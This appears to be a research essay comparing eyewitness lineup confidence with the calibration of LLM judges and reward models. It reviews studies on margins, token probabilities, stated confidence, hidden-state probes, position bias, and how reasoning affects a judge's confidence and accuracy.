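The fit is impressive, but the evidence behind it is thin. The day-later group had 378 people, under a third of the total, and only five of those at long distances picked the culprit with high confidence. A version of the model with thresholds that didn't move with distance fitted only marginally worse (p = 0.052). The account failed altogether for people who saw the lineup on the spot. Their accuracy at high confidence fell from 98% at short distances to 90% at long ones, and no simple rule described how their thresholds moved. Semmler and colleagues think these people may have been holding the face in mind rather than retrieving it from memory,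 but didn't test this.

Ayala, Smith and Wells's much larger online experiment gives stronger support. Wixted and Mickes broke its results down by simulated distance and found that 33% of witnesses picked a suspect with high confidence at 10 feet, compared with under 3% at 210 feet. The few high-confidence picks at 210 feet were still 89% accurate. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* also reports that, in four experiments, the strength of witnesses' memory made little or no difference to the link between confidence and accuracy.

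However, these accuracy figures again leave out picks of fillers. Wixted and Mickes also report the share of highly confident picks that were of a suspect rather than a filler, which was 88% at 10 and 60 feet combined, 73% at 110 and 160 feet, and just over half at 210 feet. They consider this measure misleading for courts, but it is closer to a preference judge's accuracy, and it suggests that witnesses only partly allowed for distance.

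### The case against the adjustment

Jalava, Smith and Wells disagreed with Semmler and colleagues in a 2019 paper subtitled *High confidence does not always imply high accuracy*. Several later experiments support their view. Moore, Pennekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Eyewitness Confidence Does Not Necessarily Indicate Identification Accuracy*, cite one in which highly confident witnesses were very accurate after a 10-minute delay but not after three days, a delay closer to that in a real case.

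The sharpest drop in high-confidence accuracy comes from an experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues with 3,762 people. Wixted and Mickes report that highly confident picks of a suspect were about 97% accurate at 3 metres but only 63% accurate at 20 metres, where discriminability (d′) had fallen to 0.29. They caution that people made only 19 such picks at 20 metres, so a few careless participants could have distorted the result.

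That reply is weaker than it sounds. As in Ayala, Smith and Wells's data, each pick of an innocent suspect represents six wrong picks from culprit-absent lineups. If about 7 of the 19 picks were of innocent suspects, roughly 42 people must have made a confident wrong pick, while only about 12 confidently picked the culprit. Carelessness could still explain some of this, but more than a few people would have had to be careless.

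Several viewing conditions can also be poor at once. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi (2021), in *Estimator variables can matter even for high-confidence lineup identifications*, gave 2,191 students either a very good view or one that was poor in several ways. Confident picks of a suspect were rarer after the poor view, and the researchers concluded that the difference matters most when few suspects are guilty. This is again because of the base rate, since a likelihood ratio of 30 gives 97% accuracy if half the suspects are guilty but 77% if one in ten is.

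The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, take the claim that confident witnesses are "remarkably accurate" to mean at least 95% accuracy. By that standard, 89% at 210 feet counts against the claim. Wixted and Mickes treat the same figure as mostly a success because it is far above chance after a very poor view. The error rate was several times higher at 210 feet than at 10, which matters more than either description to someone deciding whether to trust a confident verdict.

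Moore and colleagues' own experiment shows what happens when people adjust badly. They showed 1,055 children and adults a theft in virtual reality, then two lineups each. Memory was poor in every group, with d′ between 0.14 and 0.66. Adults seem to have realised this, because they picked someone with the highest confidence in only 8 of 426 lineups (2%). Children aged 5 to 8 did so in 15%. When children of any age picked a suspect with the highest confidence, they were right only about 56% of the time.

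The adults' caution fits the likelihood-ratio account, but their accuracy doesn't, because all eight of their most confident picks were wrong. Eight picks are too few to estimate accuracy, but the result suggests that people can become more cautious and still be unreliable on the picks they remain confident in.

The account's main weakness is that witnesses can only allow for a bad memory if they know it is bad. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment by Brewer and others in which witnesses answered easy or difficult questions before seeing a lineup. The questions changed what people believed about their memories without changing how well they could tell the culprit from other people. If confidence follows such beliefs, it will still track accuracy in conditions that people have learned to recognise as bad, but it may not in others.

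### What a judge would need to adjust

The Bradley-Terry formula is fixed, so it turns a margin of 2 into a probability of 0.88 whether the judge's error is large or small. In the illustrative model, keeping 92% accuracy would require a margin of 6.3 if the error doubled, or 3.2 if the responses were instead closer in quality. Either way, only about 0.5% of pairs would reach the new threshold, compared with 16% that reached the old one. A well-adjusted judge would therefore give very few confident verdicts, as the adults in virtual reality did.

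The network that produces the margin can learn some of this adjustment. If annotators often disagree with a reward model on a certain kind of prompt, training shrinks its margins there. But the network has not been trained to give smaller margins on kinds of prompts that were missing from its training data, where the error may be larger.

The distribution of margins alone doesn't reveal the problem, because larger errors and larger real differences in quality both spread the margins out. The judge produces the same distribution with t = 1 and s = 2 as with t = 2 and s = 1, but a margin of 2 means 67% accuracy in the first case and 96% in the second.

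Lineup researchers face a similar problem, since a high rate of filler picks can mean that witnesses have poor memories or that few suspects are guilty. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* explains how confidence helps distinguish these explanations. Better memory shifts suspect picks strongly towards high confidence, while a higher share of guilty suspects increases them more evenly across confidence levels. This method relies on fillers, so it doesn't apply directly to a pairwise judge.

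A second judge can provide the missing information. If the two judges have independent errors with the same variance, subtracting one judge's margin from the other's cancels the true quality gap. The difference has variance 2s², which gives us s. We can then work out t from the spread of either judge's margins.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) treats low agreement between judges as a sign of noisy rewards. It compared eight LLM judges on whether sources support the claims that cite them. When the judges disagreed, no single model reliably matched the label people settled on. The paper recommends choosing judges that agree with one another or combining several that don't.

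*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the idea to individual items. For each judge, a statistical model predicts the preference from the rest of the panel's responses, and a cross-entropy score compares the prediction q with the judge's own confidence c:

score = −[c ln q + (1 − c) ln(1 − q)].

The scores are then averaged over the judges. If a judge gives 0.95 and the panel's prediction is also 0.95, the score is 0.20. The score rises to 0.53 if the panel's prediction is 0.6, and to 1.54 if the prediction is 0.2. But a judge that gives 0.6 and matches the panel exactly scores 0.67, which is higher than the overconfident judge's 0.53. A high score therefore marks an item as risky but doesn't show whether the judge was overconfident or the item was close.

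Changing an LLM judge's settings is no substitute for this kind of information. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its next word. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tests whether it works like a witness's threshold for confidence and finds that it affects more than the threshold. Even a setting that moved only the threshold would have to move it by different amounts on different items, which requires some estimate of the judge's error on each one.

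Disagreement also can't reveal errors that the judges share. If every judge on a panel gives longer responses an extra 1.5 points, the bonus cancels out when we compare their margins, and the panel looks reliable. To find that bias, we need correctly labelled pairs, or pairs in which someone has changed the length of a response without changing its quality.

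## Reading confidence from an immediate verdict

In the noisy-judge model, the margin is given, but in practice researchers have to choose how to get a confidence score from the judge, and the method can add errors. They can use margins, token probabilities or stated percentages. If they have access to the judge's internal activity, they can also use a probe, a small second model trained to estimate whether the verdict is right.

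### Margins between two scores

WildReward, which Peng and colleagues trained on users' reactions, shows how informative a margin can be. For each response, it estimates the probabilities that the user's reaction would exceed the first, second and third of four levels. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

On the benchmark RM-Bench, accuracy rose steadily as Peng and colleagues discarded pairs with small margins. The two versions of the model were right on 77.0% and 78.4% of all pairs. Accuracy was 87% on the half with the larger margins, so it must have been about 67% to 70% on the other half.

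The raw margins are much too small to use in the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns 0.2 into a probability of only 0.55. Peng and colleagues therefore used

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(am + b))),

where a stretches the margins and b shifts them. On the pairs that they hadn't used to fit these constants, the ECE was 2.76%. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, had an ECE of 8.81%. Stretching the margins doesn't change their order, so the fit corrected only their scale. All the pairs came from the same benchmark, though, so the constants may not suit other kinds of pairs.

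Rescaling can't correct a margin that favors the wrong response. RM-Bench has a hard version that tests whether length and style mislead the judge. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model in Peng and colleagues' comparison, was right on 94.3% of pairs in RewardBench but only 42.1% of these hard pairs. The Bradley-Terry formula never assigns a probability below 0.5 to the response the model chooses, so this model was overconfident on the hard pairs whatever the size of its margins.

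Thies and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated probabilities for full rankings is also calibrated for the pairs within them, but that a model calibrated for pairs may not be calibrated for full rankings.

Some reward models assign a probability to each possible grade. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests this approach on RewardBench. It reports an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 70% for the baseline, Qwen-2.5-32B, compared with 5.2% and 91% for the best trained model. These ECEs are for grades grouped into bad, normal and good, so they aren't comparable with WildReward's error on pairs.

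An LLM judge can also score each response separately, but the margin between two scores is often zero. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of comparisons between similar candidates were ties. Comparing responses directly on 7,000 pairs cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores had tied although the reference labels favoured one response. Direct comparison produced a winner for 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. A zero margin was therefore often a result of coarse scoring, and the judge could still tell the responses apart.

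### The probability of the first token

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each one, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for "A" or "B", we can read the probabilities of those two tokens at the first step and stop there. If they are a and b, then

P(A wins) = a / (a + b),

and the confidence is the larger of P(A wins) and P(B wins). This is the logistic function of the difference between the two tokens' raw scores, or logits, so it looks just like a Bradley-Terry probability. But an LLM judge's logits needn't come from training on preference comparisons, so there is less reason to expect them to match its accuracy.

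The pointwise version in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the total probability of all tokens that express "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" tokens combined. This keeps much more information than the verdict alone. However, one commercial service returns only the 20 most probable tokens, so an unlikely verdict may be missing from the sum.

Other services return no token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude models have never supplied them and that Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro, while OpenAI's models still supplied them as of GPT-5.4.

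Dividing by a + b can also hide that the judge wasn't about to give a verdict. If it gives 0.02 to "A", 0.01 to "B" and the remaining 0.97 to words that would begin an explanation, the formula gives A a probability of 0.67, although the judge would almost certainly have written something else. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) call this a forced read. Some software does the same thing by blocking every token except the permitted verdicts.

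"When a Preference Judge's First Confidence Predicts Its Accuracy" tested five small open models as judges on 620 response pairs from JudgeBench, which has mostly technical questions, and one of the five on 419 pairs from LLMBar, which tests instruction following. The prompt ended by asking for exactly one character. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its verdict "flipped" if it chose a different response after the swap.

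For the forced read, Villuri and colleagues took whichever verdict token had the higher logit, even if the judge would have written neither. For the generated read, they let the judge write up to 500 tokens and looked for a stated decision. If they found none, they tried again with 1,500 tokens.

In the table below, a pair has no immediate verdict if the judge would have started with something other than a verdict in at least one order. The last column uses the first token where the judge led with a verdict, and uses the generated read elsewhere.

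| Judge, test and verdict labels | No immediate verdict | Flips, forced read | Flips, generating where needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench, X/Y | 49.4% | 73.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench, A/B | 33.9% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench, 1/2 | 32.4% | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, JudgeBench, X/Y | 33.7% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, JudgeBench, X/Y | 11.5% | 65.8% | 59.4% |
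| Phi-3.5-mini, JudgeBench, X/Y | 2.9% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JudgeBench, X/Y | 0.2% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, LLMBar, X/Y | 0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

The three Qwen3 judges did not start with a verdict on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs. Model size didn't predict the rate, and changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 changed it by 17 percentage points for the same model. Another research group found that Llama-3.1-8B started with a valid answer only 9.5% of the time under a multiple-choice prompt, compared with 99.8% here. A rate measured with one prompt therefore may not hold for another.

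Villuri and colleagues then pooled 924 pairs on which a Qwen3 judge hadn't started with a verdict. The forced read flipped on 829 of them (89.7%) and the generated read on 439 (47.5%). Only one of the two reads flipped on 420 pairs, and in 405 of these it was the forced read.

Because the responses had swapped places, a flip means that the judge picked the same position both times. In 827 of the 829 flips under the forced read, the judge picked the first position. When these judges hadn't reached a decision, the forced read mostly reflected which response came first.

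### Why accuracy hardly changed

The forced read had much less effect on accuracy. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of the ten conditions, including four where it did not change at all. The largest change was 6.7 points.

If a judge picks the first response in both orders, it must be right once and wrong once, so its flip rate on that pair is 100% but its accuracy is 50%. After generating text, the Qwen3 judges flipped on about half of the undecided pairs, as they would have by tossing a coin each time. Their overall accuracy on these pairs was also near chance, so the verdicts that didn't flip can't have been much better than guesses. Accuracy was near 50% either way, while the flip rate nearly doubled.

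A better judge could lose more accuracy under the forced read. If 80% of the verdicts that stayed the same after a swap were right, the same two flip rates would give an accuracy of 66% after generation but 53% under the forced read. The loss of accuracy may therefore be small because the judges were weak and the questions were hard.

The size of the models is also the study's main limitation. None had more than 8 billion parameters, and Villuri and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The other two model families nearly always led with a verdict, so the pooled result comes from Qwen3 alone. Larger judges may behave differently, but anyone who can see the token probabilities can check how often a judge leads with a verdict. The check requires one short run per pair in each order and no labels.

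That check doesn't catch every problem. For each judge, Villuri and colleagues took 300 pairs on which it opened with a verdict and compared that verdict with its conclusion after it had written more. The two differed in 5.5% of the readable cases for Qwen3-4B, 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3-8B and none for Llama-3.1-8B. Typically, the judge opened with "X" and then wrote an argument that concluded in favor of Y.

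### Undecided judges and unfair lineups

A forced read allows only two answers, so it records a choice even when the judge is undecided. Similarly, in an unfair police lineup, a witness can pick a suspect who stands out without remembering his face. The comparison is even closer if the witness isn't allowed to reject everyone. In both cases, such a choice can look like any other in the records.

In an unfair lineup, witnesses who guess pick the suspect, and their guesses become evidence against him. But a judge's preference for the first position doesn't systematically favour bad responses if the order is random, because the better response is then first half the time.

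Researchers can also detect a forced read more easily in a judge model than in an eyewitness. They can measure how much probability the judge gave to tokens other than the verdicts. They can also show it the same pair in the other order with no memory of the first attempt, whereas a witness who sees the same faces again has already been influenced by the first lineup.

Confidence usually remained informative in unfair lineups, but it may not be informative in forced reads. Villuri and colleagues measured flips and accuracy but not confidence, so we don't know from their study whether high-probability forced reads are more reliable than low-probability ones.

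### Position bias inflates confidence

Position can also affect judges that lead with a verdict. Llama-3.1-8B led with a verdict on nearly every JudgeBench pair, but still changed its verdict on 58.2% of them when the two responses swapped positions.

Suppose the content of two responses favours A by 0.5 on the logit scale, which alone would give A a probability of 0.62. Suppose also that whichever response comes first gets a bonus of 2. With A first, the total is 2.5 in A's favour, and the judge picks A with confidence 0.92. With B first, the total is 1.5 in B's favour, and the judge picks B with confidence 0.82. Its confidence averages 0.87, but it can be right in only one of the two orders.

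Every flipped pair has an accuracy of exactly 50% across the two orders. If f is the share of pairs that flip, the judge's accuracy across both orders can't exceed

1 − f/2,

even if every other verdict is right. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is about 71%. For Qwen3-8B with the labels 1 and 2, it is about 55% under the forced read. If such a judge's average confidence is above that limit, it must be overconfident, and we can tell this without knowing a single right answer. The reverse doesn't hold, because a judge that never flips may still prefer the worse response every time.

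### Stated probabilities

The other simple readout is to ask the judge how likely its verdict is to be right, or how likely A is to be better than B. This works on any LLM judge, including those that don't return token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that token probabilities exist whether or not anyone asks for them. A stated number, however, is an additional answer that the model has to write, and it can introduce errors of its own.

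Landesberg compared the two methods on 490 pairs. For the stated version, Landesberg prompted the judge for the probability that A was better, as a single number with no explanation. The token version used the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B". Landesberg says the judge gave only a letter, but the printed prompt puts the letter between the label "CHOICE:" and a confidence rating. In either format, the judge wrote no reasoning before the letter, so the token probabilities come from an immediate verdict unless the model did hidden reasoning first.

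Landesberg sorted the pairs into five bins by the probability given to A, then checked how often A had really won.

| Probability given to A | Stated: average | Stated: A won | Token: average | Token: A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

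The average error across the bins was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities, counting each bin equally regardless of how many pairs it contained. Most token probabilities were in the two outer bins, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37, so their ordinary ECE, which weights bins by size, would probably be above 0.3.

The stated probabilities were better but still crude. Between 0.2 and 0.8, they barely predicted which response would win, since A won 41%, 53% and 46% of the time in the three middle bins. Only the outer bins clearly separated A's wins from its losses.

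Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability makes the model deliberate about its uncertainty. That may be so, but the prompt ruled out any written deliberation. Also, one version asked for a winner and the other for a probability, so the wording could explain some of the difference.

Stated numbers aren't always the better choice. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two methods on multiple-choice questions rather than judging. The ECE was about equal in English, but in African languages it was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two language models answering factual questions and traced their inflated stated confidence to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. Adjusting these components made the models better calibrated.

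Newer models may be better at stating their confidence. Hsiao found that on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, scores based on stated confidence followed human ratings of single responses better than scores based on token probabilities on tasks where human raters disagree. But the test did not measure calibration on pairs. The best-performing prompt also told the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and made it argue both sides in writing before answering, so its answer was not a first verdict.

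### How overconfident are LLM judges?

Studies usually find that LLM judges are overconfident. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 350 JudgeBench pairs, each with one correct response and one that was subtly wrong. They asked for a verdict, then a confidence score from 0 to 100, and only then an explanation, although several of the models reason before they answer. They also collected token probabilities for eight of the models and, in a third test, asked each question ten times.

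GPT-4o was right on 49.7% of pairs, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 39% for its stated confidence and 45% for its token probabilities. GPT-4.1 was right on 63.1%, with an ECE of 26% for stated confidence and 34% for token probabilities. Stated confidence had the lower ECE for six of the eight models with both readouts. One of the two exceptions was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose token probabilities had an ECE of only 7%.

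Some of the accuracy figures are puzzling because they fall well below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses. Mistral-Nemo scored 20.3% and GPT-4.1-nano 26.9%. Tian and colleagues don't explain this, but they may have counted a pair as right only if the judge chose correctly with the responses in both orders. That rule would lower accuracy without lowering confidence, so the judges would look more overconfident than they are on a single verdict.

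An overconfident judge's confidence can still be useful. GPT-4.1's was badly calibrated, but it separated fairly good verdicts from ones that were no better than guesses. On 38% of the pairs, its stated confidence was within 10 points of either end of the scale, presumably almost always the top. It was right on 83% of these pairs, which implies an accuracy of about 51% on the rest.

The difficulty of the test also has a large effect on calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured stated confidence on both JudgeBench and the easier RewardBench. A version of Llama 8B trained for judging had an accuracy of 84% and an ECE of 0.7% on RewardBench, compared with 55% and 26% on JudgeBench. These aren't first confidences, because the judges reasoned in writing first.

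If the judge was overconfident throughout JudgeBench, its average confidence there was about 81%, only 3 points lower than on RewardBench, while its accuracy was 29 points lower. It looked almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench, the easier test, because its usual confidence happened to match its accuracy there. Witnesses who see a culprit from far away make far fewer confident identifications, but this judge barely lowered its confidence on the harder test.

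### Probes on hidden states

A language model represents its input as lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it updates from layer to layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a fitted weight and adds up the results to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. The probe doesn't change the judge or require it to generate extra text.

Radharapu and colleagues trained their probes on 4,000 pairs with known answers, choosing the weights that minimised the Brier score. They took the hidden states from a middle layer at the last token of the judge's output. By then the judge, which had been told to say if it was unsure, had explained its reasoning. The probes therefore measured confidence after reasoning, and the results don't show how well a probe would work before the judge starts to write.

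On new pairs from the dataset used for training, the probes were much better calibrated than stated confidence. For six judges on questions with checkable answers, the ECE ranged from 2% to 8% for the probes and from 7% to 21% for stated confidence. The probes also had a lower ECE for these six judges on JudgeBench, which wasn't used to train the probes. But on RewardBench the probes had a higher ECE than stated confidence for all eight judges tested, because the probes' confidence was too low on easy pairs.

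The probes were much less effective at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, their AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.71, compared with 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence, and the two differed by at most 0.025 for six of seven judges. The main benefit was therefore a better confidence scale, as with WildReward's two fitted constants. The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts, while the stated confidence was left uncorrected. A fairer test would first use the same labels to rescale the stated confidence. Rescaling might remove much of the probes' advantage in calibration, and unlike a probe, it wouldn't require access to the judge's hidden states.

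## Confidence before and after the judge reasons

Many LLM judges write an argument before they give a verdict, which lets them check a calculation or compare two responses point by point. But confidence measured from token probabilities is often a worse guide to accuracy after the argument than before it. By the time the judge reaches the verdict, it has already written which response is better, and the verdict token only repeats this.

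### Why the verdict token looks certain

Suppose that on a close pair, a judge would argue for A in 70% of runs and for B in the other 30%. If r is the reasoning it writes, then

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r),

where the sum covers everything the judge might write. P(A | r) is close to 1 when the reasoning favours A and close to 0 when it favours B, because models rarely contradict a conclusion they have just written. The total is about 0.7, but no single run shows this. In each run, the judge writes one argument and then gives the matching verdict a probability of nearly 1. An easy pair, on which the judge would argue for A every time, ends with the same number.

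Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, ran into this problem while studying judges that check claims against evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. On 150 claims whose evidence the dataset labels as conflicting, four recent judges still answered "supports" or "refutes" 21% to 48% of the time. To see whether "conflicting" had been a close second, Xu looked at the probabilities that one judge, gpt-oss-120b, assigned to the verdict words.

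Across 279 usable responses, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. "Conflicting" ranked second only once. In all 57 cases where the judge wrongly took a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was not among the 20 most probable tokens. The required format put the reasoning before the verdict, and Xu concludes that the verdict token copied a decision the judge had already made in its reasoning.

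Xu had first asked gpt-oss-120b for a single letter. The next most likely tokens after the chosen letter were mostly punctuation marks and word fragments, and the other three verdict letters each had a probability below one in ten billion. The model probably reasoned before it wrote the letter, because users can turn down its reasoning but not switch it off, so this result doesn't show that immediate verdicts are just as uninformative.

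In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found similar saturation when GPT-4.1-mini judged whether a source supported a claim or a summary in three public datasets. Its verdict had a probability above 0.999 on 99.4% to 100% of items, and the AUROC of these probabilities was 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. For three Qwen3.5 models tested on two of the datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, so wrong verdicts tended to have higher probabilities than right ones.

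In principle, we could use such a signal by reversing it. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, this would turn an AUROC of 0.325 on news summaries into 0.675. On claims checked against Wikipedia, though, it would give only 0.52, and we would need labelled verdicts to know when to reverse the signal.

Reasoning may not fully explain Qi and colleagues' results. They attribute the saturation to JSON, the structured format of the judge's answer. They say the verdict comes at the end of the analysis, but their sample prompt asks for the "final_answer and analysis", in that order. If some judges followed that order, their verdict tokens came before the written analysis. Xu's result is better evidence for the copying mechanism because his format definitely put the reasoning first.

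Saturated probabilities can still be useful. Qi and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini on texts generated for the job site Indeed, where they work. Its verdict probabilities had an AUROC of 0.91 for whether a text was logically plausible and 0.84 for whether it mentioned relevant skills. On two tests of factual accuracy, the figures were 0.72 and 0.71.

A low ECE doesn't rule out saturation. Tian and colleagues report an ECE of 7% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but a judge that always gave a probability of 1 and was right 93% of the time would have the same ECE.

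### Looking for doubt in the reasoning

The judge's written reasoning may still show its uncertainty even if the probability of the verdict token no longer does. Qi and colleagues told their judge to list the claims in a text, check each one against the source and then give a verdict. Their main measure was the share of steps that agreed with the final verdict. They also measured how evenly the claims were split and how many of the judge's quotations appeared in the source. Simpler measures included the length of the analysis and the number of words such as "however" and "not". A logistic regression, fitted to labelled verdicts, combined all seven measures into one confidence score.

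On the three public datasets, this score had AUROCs of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini, far higher than those of the model's token probabilities. For the Qwen3.5 models, the score's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.70. The comparison with token probabilities somewhat favours the new score, because it comes from a regression trained on labelled verdicts, which the token probabilities did not use.

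It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from checking the steps against the verdict. On the Wikipedia claims, a count of negative words alone had an AUROC of 0.72, almost as good as the full score. In a separate comparison on the same dataset, step agreement alone reached only 0.53. One reason may be that a sound argument can include steps that support either verdict. If one of a text's three claims is false, "no" is the right verdict on the text, even though two of the three steps support "yes".

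Consistent reasoning can also be wrong. In 59% of the judge's errors on the Wikipedia claims, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict. The method also doesn't cover pairwise verdicts. A good comparison of two responses usually includes points in favour of each, so a pairwise version would have to weigh the points as well as count them.

Xu found more direct evidence that a judge can detect a conflict and still give a one-sided verdict. In a new conversation, he gave each judge the same claim and evidence, asked only whether the evidence both supported and refuted the claim, and requested quotations. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly taken a side, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. Xu excluded the other two judges because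 they often missed conflicts that they had reported in their own verdicts.

The new question may have drawn attention to a conflict the judge had overlooked the first time. In another test, however, the judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. When they took a side on a conflicting claim, their lists contained evidence against that side in 67% of cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and 70% for Claude Sonnet 5.

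Stated confidence reflected a little of this doubt. An older panel of three judges averaged 0.90 confidence when it took a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when it correctly took a side. The difference was statistically clear but too small to be very useful, since 86% of the panel's errors on conflicting claims had a confidence of at least 0.85.

### Two meanings of confidence

Confidence before reasoning and confidence after it can differ even if both are perfectly calibrated. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien et al., 2026) explains that the first should estimate whether the model can solve the problem, and the second whether the answer it produced is right. Suppose a model would solve a problem in 6 out of 10 attempts. The ideal confidence before reasoning is 0.6 on every attempt, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. The ideal confidence after reasoning is 1 on the six successful attempts and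 0 on the other four, which gives a Brier score of 0.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, to state both numbers. During training, each model attempted every problem several times. Its reward for the confidence stated before reasoning was

1 − (confidence − share of attempts that were right)²,

and its reward for the confidence stated after reasoning was

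1 − (confidence − c)²,

where c is 1 if that particular answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

On mathematics problems, confidence stated after reasoning had an AUROC of 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one. Versions trained to state confidence only before reasoning reached 0.68 and 0.51. For the larger model, the two methods had almost the same ECE (0.022 and 0.023), so the difference in AUROC would not have been visible from calibration alone.

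This is good evidence that the earliest confidence is not always the most informative. The size of the gap may be misleading, though. Finlay and colleagues noticed that confidence stated before reasoning tends to collapse to a few values during training, and they added a warm-up stage to their own method to prevent this. The before-only models may have collapsed in the same way, since the larger one gave nearly constant confidence.

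Confidence stated after reasoning isn't always informative either. When Finlay and colleagues trained the same models only to answer correctly, the models' stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53.

These models answered questions and did not judge other models' responses. A judge's first confidence falls between the two kinds that Finlay and colleagues describe, because it refers to a particular verdict but comes before any written reasoning. If the judge switches from A to B after reasoning, its first confidence still refers to A. That confidence may show that the pair was difficult, but we can't read it as the probability that B is better.

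Asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same output may also disturb the confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied this in the hidden states of small language models. They averaged the hidden states for high stated confidence and subtracted the average for low confidence to get a "confidence direction". They found an "accuracy direction" in the same way, by comparing questions the model usually got right with those it usually got wrong. They measured the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

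When the model only rated its confidence, the similarity reached 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that hidden states associated with high confidence had become more like those associated with wrong answers. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", and their calibration method avoids it by collecting the answer and the confidence in separate runs.

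The figures for this reversal come from one base model with 7 billion parameters, and the two extremes come from different layers. The figures also describe directions in the hidden states and don't show that the model's stated scores ranked its answers in the wrong order. Finlay and colleagues' models gave a solution and a confidence rating in the same output, and the ratings were informative, so training can at least prevent the stated scores from becoming useless.

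### Does reasoning improve the verdict?

Reasoning might still be worthwhile, even with less informative confidence, if it made verdicts much more accurate. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared quick and reasoned verdicts from 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each judge was given the reference answer and marked answers written by other models as correct or incorrect. The limit was 10 tokens for a quick verdict and 8,192 for a reasoned one.

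Eight of the 13 judges were more accurate with quick verdicts on mathematics, and eight were more accurate with reasoned verdicts on general reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Across all the tests, the four judges with at least 8 billion parameters were 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points more accurate with quick verdicts, while seven of the nine smaller judges were more accurate with reasoned ones.

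On the mathematics problems, the judge had the reference answer and often needed only to compare two numbers, so the result doesn't mean that judges can evaluate difficult proofs quickly. The quick prompt also included an instruction to focus on the final answer, which may have helped as much as the shorter format did.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested pairwise judges without reference answers. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts differed. Most judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. On hard pairs, in which one model had written both responses, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse without reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

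Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges depend more on reasoning, but their own figures make the example of Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3 less convincing. With reasoning, Qwen3-30B was the more consistent of the two. It was inconsistent on 41% of the hard pairs, compared with 47% for DeepSeek-V3.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues had the judge write one set of criteria for each question and use it for every comparison, which cut inconsistency by 16%. This may be a way for a judge to reason without arguing for a side. A judge that has written only its criteria hasn't yet picked a winner, so the verdict token might still carry useful information. This is a guess, because they did not measure confidence.

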